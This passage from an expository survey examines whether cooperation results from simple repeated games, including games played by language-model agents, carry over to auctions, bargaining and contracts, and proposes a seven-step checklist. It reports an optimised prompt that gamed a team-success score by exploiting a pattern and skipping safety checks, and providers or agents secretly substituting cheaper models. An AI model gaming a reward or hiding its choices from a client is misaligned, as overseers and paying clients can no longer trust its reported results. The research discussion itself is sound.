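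Other rules give different results. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that the equilibria don't change if agents can only give each other gifts during play. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's finding that players can't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each promises payments without the other's consent.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents can give gifts during play | Same equilibria as without gifts |
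| Each player commits to payments alone | No cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
| One agent proposes any payment rule, and all must accept | Highest total reward in every equilibrium, with all the gain going to the proposer |
| Two or more agents may propose | Some equilibria may fall short of the highest total |
| All propose, vote and sign, as in CoopEval | Full cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is defection |

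Whether contracts produce cooperation therefore depends on who may propose them, who must agree to them, and what actions are available in the underlying game.

In their experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues designed one type of contract for each game and let the agents choose a single number in it, rather than write arbitrary contracts. In a public goods game where agents could invest any amount from 0 to 1, the contract charged them in proportion to how much they held back. With two agents, any rate above 0.4 makes full investment the best choice. A contract can therefore be simple even when the action set is continuous, provided that the charge rises with the amount held back.

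More complex games required more help from the designers, who worked out in advance what counted as cooperation, so the agents only had to agree on the size of the payment or fine. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, and the contract paid a fixed amount for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples, the contract fined agents for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby.

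In almost every game, agents trained with contracts earned a much higher total reward than agents trained without them. With four or eight agents in Cleanup, however, standard training with contracts fell short. Training the agents first on randomly chosen contracts, and only then teaching them which to propose, worked much better. According to Tewolde and colleagues, later studies by Yocum and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues applied contracts to language models, including in games with many steps.

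### Shirking on unlisted actions

CoopEval's contracts set a payment for every action a player can take. Most real contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot list everything that matters. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares this problem to that of specifying an AI agent's reward, which also leaves out some of what the designer wants.

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. A contract pays 2 points for cooperating. If players could also choose a sham action that costs nothing and gives nothing but counts as cooperation under the contract, each would do best by choosing it. The payments would then cancel, and both players would earn the same as if they had defected, although the record would show full compliance.

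Companies that sell access to language models face a similar temptation. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that a provider paid for each token (a short piece of text) can cut its costs by secretly running a cheaper model, because customers can't see which model produced the text. Saig and colleagues propose paying for measured quality instead.

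*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an agent that secretly chooses both a model and how much computation to spend on a task. The client pays the agent a share of the value it produces. At a certain share, the agent switches models, a change that would be missed if its choices were treated as a single level of effort. In simulations based on two benchmarks, simple learning algorithms for the client and the agent came close to the theoretical solution, which suggests that a simple contract can work even when the agent has two hidden choices.

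Paying agents for results doesn't guarantee that they make the intended effort. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) paired agents and had each choose from its own set of options. The agents could see each option's value but not which one was unsafe. Each agent could either earn a private reward or pay to find out which of its partner's options was unsafe and post a warning. The pair succeeded if both agents then chose their best safe option.

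Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the prompt of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate of paying for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompt exploited the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A contract that paid for team success would have rewarded this shortcut in full until conditions changed.

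The same study shows that a model's choice in isolation can be a misleading guide to its behavior in the full game. In a simplified version, a program played the partner, so the model only had to decide whether to pay for information. Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. In the full game, it chose to get the information 56% of the time when it was free but only 6% when it cost 0.15, although two agents who both got the information and used it correctly would have gained at any cost below 0.30.

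A relational contract can cover some of what a formal contract leaves out, because a buyer who notices poor work can end the relationship even if the supplier broke no written term. Suppose a supplier with a discount factor of 0.8 earns 1 per round from honest work and 2 if it secretly lowers quality, and loses the contract if caught. Honest work is worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 over the whole relationship. If the buyer catches poor work with probability q each round, cheating is worth 2 / [1 − 0.8(1 − q)], which is more than 5 whenever q is below 25%. In a two-action game where everyone sees every move, q is 100%, so the same supplier would stay honest.

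The buyer can respond in ways other than ending the contract. In the model in *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), an agent has to make an effort to learn the facts before it acts, and it prefers one action whatever the facts are. The other party can pay to verify the agent's work, give the agent less work or dismiss it. Ahmadzadeh shows that reducing the workload is always useful, even when verification is cheap. Like the lenient punishments in the helping game, a smaller workload lets the parties respond to a suspected breach without ending their cooperation.

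## Checks to make before applying a result elsewhere

In no-limit poker a player can bet almost any number of chips, which makes the full game too large to solve. People who write poker programs have long solved a smaller version, called an abstraction, and used its solution to play the full game. An abstraction may allow only a few bet sizes, or treat different situations as the same, for example by ignoring the difference between a jack and a queen. Replacing every possible price with "cooperate" and "defect" is also an abstraction, so the poker research is a good guide to what such a replacement can guarantee.

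### Full-game regret

Let Sᵢ be the set of all strategies open to agent i in the full game, and Xᵢ the smaller set that the abstraction allows. Let σ be the strategies that all the agents follow, σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except i, and uᵢ agent i's average payoff. Agent i's regret within the small game is the most it could gain by switching to another strategy in Xᵢ:

max over s in Xᵢ of uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ).

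Full-game regret replaces Xᵢ with Sᵢ:

max over s in Sᵢ of uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ).

The full game's action set Sᵢ contains every action in the small game's set Xᵢ, so a player's regret in the full game is at least as large as in the small game. In the one-round traveler's dilemma, two players who both name $5 have no regret if they can name only $2 or $5, but each has a regret of $1 in the full game, because naming $4 instead would earn $6.

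To calculate full-game regret, a researcher also has to specify how the other agents respond to moves that the small game lacks. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes a rule that Gilpin and colleagues used for poker, which treats an unfamiliar bet as the familiar bet closest to it in ratio. If the small game has bets of 4 and 8 chips, a bet of 5 counts as 4, because 5/4 is less than 8/5. Rivals can exploit this rounding. A seller that rounded its rival's prices to Calvano and colleagues' 15-price grid would not notice an undercut of 0.019. Near the monopoly price, that undercut would raise the rival's profit by almost 3% in every round.

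### When more options make a strategy worse

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, researchers usually measure a strategy by its exploitability, which is the value of the game under perfect play minus the least the strategy can earn against any opponent in the full game. The sum of the two players' exploitabilities equals the sum of their full-game regrets.

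Waugh and colleagues used a six-card version of poker that is small enough to solve exactly. Each player had 12 chips and could choose among 12 bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all remaining chips. They solved versions with fewer bet sizes and measured how much each solution could lose in the full game, in thousandths of a chip per hand.

| Bet sizes allowed | Both players limited | Only this player limited |
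|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Pot, twice the pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| All four | 94.0 | 0.4 |

When both players had limited bet sizes, adding a pot-sized bet to the all-in bet raised exploitability by more than half. Exploitability was even higher, at 390.4, when one player had all 12 sizes and the other had only the pot-sized and all-in bets.

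A simplified form of Waugh and colleagues' example shows how this can happen. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's are the negatives of these.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 | 6 |

With perfect play in the full game, the row player chooses B eight times out of nine and averages at least 5.33. Suppose the small game contains only B and c. The row player then has to choose B, which never earns less than 5 in the full game, so the exploitability of this solution is 0.33. If the small game also includes A, the solution switches to A, which earns 8 against c, because the opponent cannot play d there. In the full game the opponent can play d and hold A to 0, so exploitability rises to 5.33.

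Waugh and colleagues prove that the last column of the poker table can't get worse as bet sizes are added. When the opponent has every action of the full game, the solution is the available strategy with the best worst case, and adding strategies can't make that worst case worse. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (Fujii, 2023) relies on this theorem to measure which information matters in a card game, so it hides information from only one player. In large games, however, leaving even one side unsimplified is rarely feasible.

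Some newer methods correct the small game as they solve it. *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018) presents algorithms that start with a coarse version of the game and restore missing information wherever it causes errors. They stop when the solution is provably close to an equilibrium of the full game, in some cases with only 0.9% of its decision points. Testing in the full game is still standard. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) had a language model decide which poker hands to treat alike, then judged the grouping by calculating the best possible reply in the ungrouped game.

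### Why regret does not determine cooperation

All these guarantees concern how much a strategy could lose. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a given player the same payoff, so low regret narrows down the result. But a social dilemma can have many equilibria with very different payoffs. The table uses the continuous dilemma with neutral payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6.

| What both agents do | Cooperation | Payoff per round | Full-game regret per round |
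|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate halfway, with grim trigger | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cooperate fully, with grim trigger | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Three of these pairs have zero regret, and their cooperation rates range from 0% to 100%. Of the two pairs that cooperate fully, only the one with grim trigger would withstand an agent that looked for ways to earn more. Regret can therefore help test a claim about why agents cooperate, but it is almost no use for predicting how much they will.

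Bounds do exist for games that aren't zero-sum. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024) describes a framework by Kroer and Sandholm for any game in which players remember what they have seen and done, as well as a later extension to continuous choices. But these bounds also limit what a player could gain by deviating, so even a bound of zero would be consistent with three of the four rows. Schmid's thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), covers only two-player zero-sum games, partly because the usual solutions lose their appealing guarantees in other games.

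### Empirical game analysis

Researchers can still look for profitable deviations in a game that is too complicated to write down, as long as they can simulate it. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey this approach, which has four stages:

1. Choose a few strategies for each agent.
2. Simulate the combinations many times and average the payoffs to obtain a table.
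3. Find an equilibrium of that table.
4. Search the full simulator for a strategy that earns more against this equilibrium. If there is one, add it and repeat.

In one example, three bidders compete in a series of three first-price auctions. Each offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of those it has already won. In 10,000 simulations of each combination, bidders who all offered 30% earned 51.5 each on average. A bidder who switched to 50% earned 44.2, and one who switched to 70% earned 28.9, so offering 30% is an equilibrium among the three listed offers. A simulated switch to 40% also earned less, at 50.5. But 30% is the lowest offer on the list. An equilibrium at the edge of a list needs to be tested against options beyond that edge, such as 20% here, before anyone treats it as an equilibrium of the auction itself.

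*Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) traces Leibo and colleagues' payoff matrices for grid worlds to the same approach. Such a matrix completes only the second stage. The search in the fourth stage now usually uses deep reinforcement learning to train a new agent against the current equilibrium.

Adding strategies this way has an advantage over simply enlarging the menu. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) points out that the lowest full-game regret achievable with the included strategies never rises as more are added. This is compatible with the poker result, because the equilibrium a solver picks may not be the combination with the lowest regret.

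The seven steps below adapt these methods to claims about cooperation.

### Step 1: State which kind of transfer is claimed

A claim that a result carries over should name the agents, the target setting and the measure of cooperation. It should also say whether the level of cooperation, the direction of an effect or the mechanism behind it is expected to transfer. To support a claim about level, an experimenter needs a measure that means the same thing in both settings. A claim about direction requires at least two conditions in each setting, such as a long and a short expected future. To support a claim about mechanism, the experimenter has to interfere with play, for example by forcing a defection and recording the response.

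Writing down the exact claim being applied prevents a common mistake, in which a study shows that longer games raise cooperation and a reader concludes that the cooperation rate will carry over. A precise claim can still rest on a bad measure. For example, "the share of low bids" would score bid rotation, in which bidders cooperate by taking turns to win, as half cooperation and half defection.

### Step 2: Refine the action set

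The next step is to add intermediate actions while keeping the two extreme actions fixed. At least three sizes of action set are necessary, because two can't show whether an effect levels off. For each set, the experimenter should recalculate the single-round equilibria and the discount factor that cooperation requires.

Agents also need equal experience with each option. For a tabular learner, that means the same number of updates per table entry on every grid. For a language model, any examples of play in the prompt will cover two options better than a hundred, so leaving examples out is simplest. The poker result suggests adding a condition in which only one agent gets more options, since rivals in a real market may not share the same ones.

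This step detects cooperation that lasts only because the next less cooperative action is too large a change to be worth making, but it can't show the effect of adding a new kind of action, such as ending a contract.

### Step 3: Search for profitable deviations outside the menu

One check is to freeze all agents but one and look for the most profitable strategy the remaining agent could use in the full game. If the frozen agents have a short memory and few states, a computer can calculate this strategy exactly. Otherwise, a learning algorithm can search for it. The search has to allow plans that last many rounds, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that undercutting once was rarely profitable in their pricing market, while a longer plan usually was.

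If a deviation is profitable, the frozen agents don't deter it. They may have been unable to, so another check is whether they could have learned a strategy that does. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing strategies by hand, one that forgives and one that never does, and stored both in tables the same size as the ones their sellers used. Lack of capacity therefore could not explain why the sellers had learned neither. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders would have failed this check because they had no memory of earlier rounds and so could not punish a deviation.

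A learning algorithm's failure to find a profitable deviation is weak evidence that none exists, because the algorithm may have searched badly. The largest gain it finds is only a lower limit on regret in the full game.

### Step 4: Match frozen agents with strangers

An experimenter can test whether cooperation depends on habits that outsiders don't share by pairing each agent with partners from separate training runs, with learning switched off. For language models, the unfamiliar partner should be a different model with a differently worded prompt, because a second copy of the same model is nearly identical to the first. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expect rematching, forced price changes and scripted opponents to work for neural-network agents as well as for tabular ones.

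If cooperation collapses when agents are rematched with strangers, the original cooperation rate was specific to the original pair. If cooperation survives, the strangers may simply have the same habit, as could happen with models trained on much the same text. Rematching agents with their learning switched off also misses any cooperation they would recover by learning further, as the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study partly did.

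### Step 5: Add features of the target setting one at a time

Private values, extra participants, messages, hidden effort and the option to leave could each change cooperation. If a study adds them all at once, nobody can tell which one mattered.

Adding one feature at a time avoids this but misses interactions between features, such as a punishment that stops working once agents can renegotiate. Testing every combination of five features takes 32 versions of the game. A smaller design has 12: the small game, the small game with each feature added alone, the full setting, and the full setting with each feature removed alone. If a feature's effect in the small game differs from its effect in the full setting, it interacts with the other features.

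### Step 6: Compare with people or field data

Wellman and colleagues stress that a simulator is a simplification. Agents could pass every earlier test in a simulated market that leaves out something important. Records from real auctions or contracts can reveal what is missing. For instance, an experimenter who knew about the Ticino cartel would let agents submit cover bids.

If adding actions changes cooperation in the same direction for people and for AI agents, the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But human behavior is the standard only when the agents are supposed to imitate people. Field data record what a particular group of agents did, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that such records can't identify why prices stayed high, because they rarely show what would have happened after a deviation.

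### Step 7: Fix in advance what would count as failure

The criteria for deciding whether a result carried over depend on the other steps, but the experimenter has to write them down before running any of those steps. Otherwise, the experimenter can see cooperation fall from 80% to 30% and still claim that "the direction carried over". The plan should state the largest acceptable change, the number of games and how unreadable replies will be treated.

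A test should count as passed only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the acceptable range. A lack of statistical significance isn't enough, since few differences will be significant in a small study. When scores run from 0 to 100, 200 games on each of two menus give a 95% interval of at most about 10 points either side of the measured difference. The plan should also specify which tests are decisive. If seven independent tests each have a 5% chance of failing by accident, at least one will fail about 30% of the time.

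Setting criteria in advance prevents anyone from reinterpreting a result to suit themselves, but it doesn't ensure that the limits are sensible. A tolerance of 10 points, for example, may be too loose for a drug-supply auction and too strict for a game between chatbots.

### Minimum extra tests by setting

The table lists what steps 2 and 5 should include at a minimum in each setting, along with the measures to report.

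| Setting | Actions to add | Conditions to add | Measures | Result that blocks the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | Smaller bid steps, down to the real one | Private values, one more bidder | Price and who wins, compared with a single auction | The collusive price disappears at the real bid step, or also occurs in a single auction |
| Bargaining | Finer units of money, counter-offers, walking away | A cost of waiting, two issues that the sides value differently | Deal rate, joint value and division, each reported separately | The three measures move in different directions |
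| Repeated contracts | Graded effort, leaving, a sham action that meets the terms | Effort that the other side sees only imperfectly | Value delivered as well as compliance | Compliance stays high while delivered value falls |

Some of these features already exist in simulators. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) built a bargaining game in which two players divide several types of item. Each player has private values for the items and a private outside offer, and can reveal whether that offer is high or low. On its turn, a player can accept, walk away or propose another division. An experimenter could start with public values and no outside offers, then add one feature at a time.

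### A worked example: a procurement auction

Suppose a study finds that a language model cooperates in 80% of rounds in a repeated two-action dilemma, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. From this, a consultant concludes that suppliers who use the model will keep bids low in a procurement auction.

Stating the claim precisely can reveal an error before any experiment is run. For example, cooperation between agents in a dilemma does not support the claim that suppliers will bid low in a procurement auction, where the lowest bid wins. Low bids would benefit the buyer, and the original dilemma had no buyer. Suppliers who cooperate with each other would keep bids high at the buyer's expense, so the evidence could at most support the opposite claim, that bids will stay above the competitive level.

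In an auction with two suppliers, each has a cost of 60, the maximum bid is 100, and a coin toss settles ties. Even if cooperating means bidding 100, the 80% rate doesn't determine the price, which also depends on how often the two cooperate in the same round and what a defector bids. Both bid 100 in 60% to 80% of rounds, so the average winning bid is 96 to 98 if defecting means bidding 90, and about 84 to 92 if it means bidding 61. The claim about level therefore fails here, which leaves the claim about mechanism, that the suppliers bid high because each expects the other to retaliate.

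Changing the menu alters the incentives for this too. If both bid 100, each earns 20 per round on average.

| Permitted bids | Profit from the best undercut | Profit per round after retaliation | Lowest δ that supports bids of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 100 | 30 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Whole numbers from 90 to 100 | 39 | 15 | 0.79 |
| Whole numbers from 61 to 100 | 39 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

Adding more bids between 90 and 100 makes high bids harder to sustain, because a supplier can now undercut by 1. Then extending the menu down to 61 makes high bids easier to sustain than they were with the original menu, because retaliation hurts more. An experimenter who stopped after the first change could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a real auction.

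The search for deviations would hold one supplier's strategy fixed and let the other make any bid. If the first supplier ignored a cut from 100 to 99, its rival could win every round and earn 39 instead of 20. Matching with strangers matters a lot here because competing companies may well use different models.

The experimenter could add suppliers next. With whole-number bids down to 61 and a discount factor of 0.8, five suppliers who share the work at random can just sustain a price of 100, but six can't. Making costs private after that would make cheating harder to recognise. To compare the agents with known cartels, the experimenter could check whether they find anything like those cartels' rotation and cover bids.

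A reasonable test of the claim would compare the average winning bid with the same model's bids in single auctions, where retaliation is impossible. The claim might fail if the difference is less than 10, or if more than half of it disappears when the bidders are strangers. Until someone runs these tests, a buyer can't use the 80% figure to predict whether bids will be high or low.

### The cost of checking

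Most research groups may lack the computing power or money to run all of these checks. Calculating full-game regret generally requires finding the best reply in the full game, which can take a great deal of computation, according to *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. With language models, every simulated round also costs money, and training a new agent against one may take thousands of games.

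The objection applies less to checking a single result than to solving the whole game. Three agents with ten strategies each have 1,000 possible combinations. As Wellman and colleagues explain, testing one combination for profitable deviations requires only the payoffs for that combination and for those in which a single agent switches strategy, 28 in total. Experimenters can save more work by running the quick checks first and skipping the rest if the result fails a decisive one. Stating the claim and recalculating the thresholds takes an afternoon, and rematching requires no new training. A few scripted deviations can refute a claim that no agent would gain by cheating, although they can't confirm it.

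How much checking is worthwhile also depends on what people will do with the result. A company choosing which of two models to test further needs less evidence than a regulator deciding whether to ban a model from public tenders.

Some claims don't need a richer game. A two-action study is enough when the real decision has two actions, such as signing or refusing a contract, or staying in or leaving a clock auction, provided that the information and partners are also realistic. It can refute a universal claim, because if one model retaliates in a simple dilemma, it is false that language models never retaliate. It can also show that a prompt changes behaviour in that same game. Such studies take few resources to run, so they are useful for finding effects worth testing elsewhere.

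Cooperation fell with Martínez-Martínez and Normann's slider even though the theoretical thresholds were equal, so equal thresholds aren't a good enough reason to skip testing the richer game.
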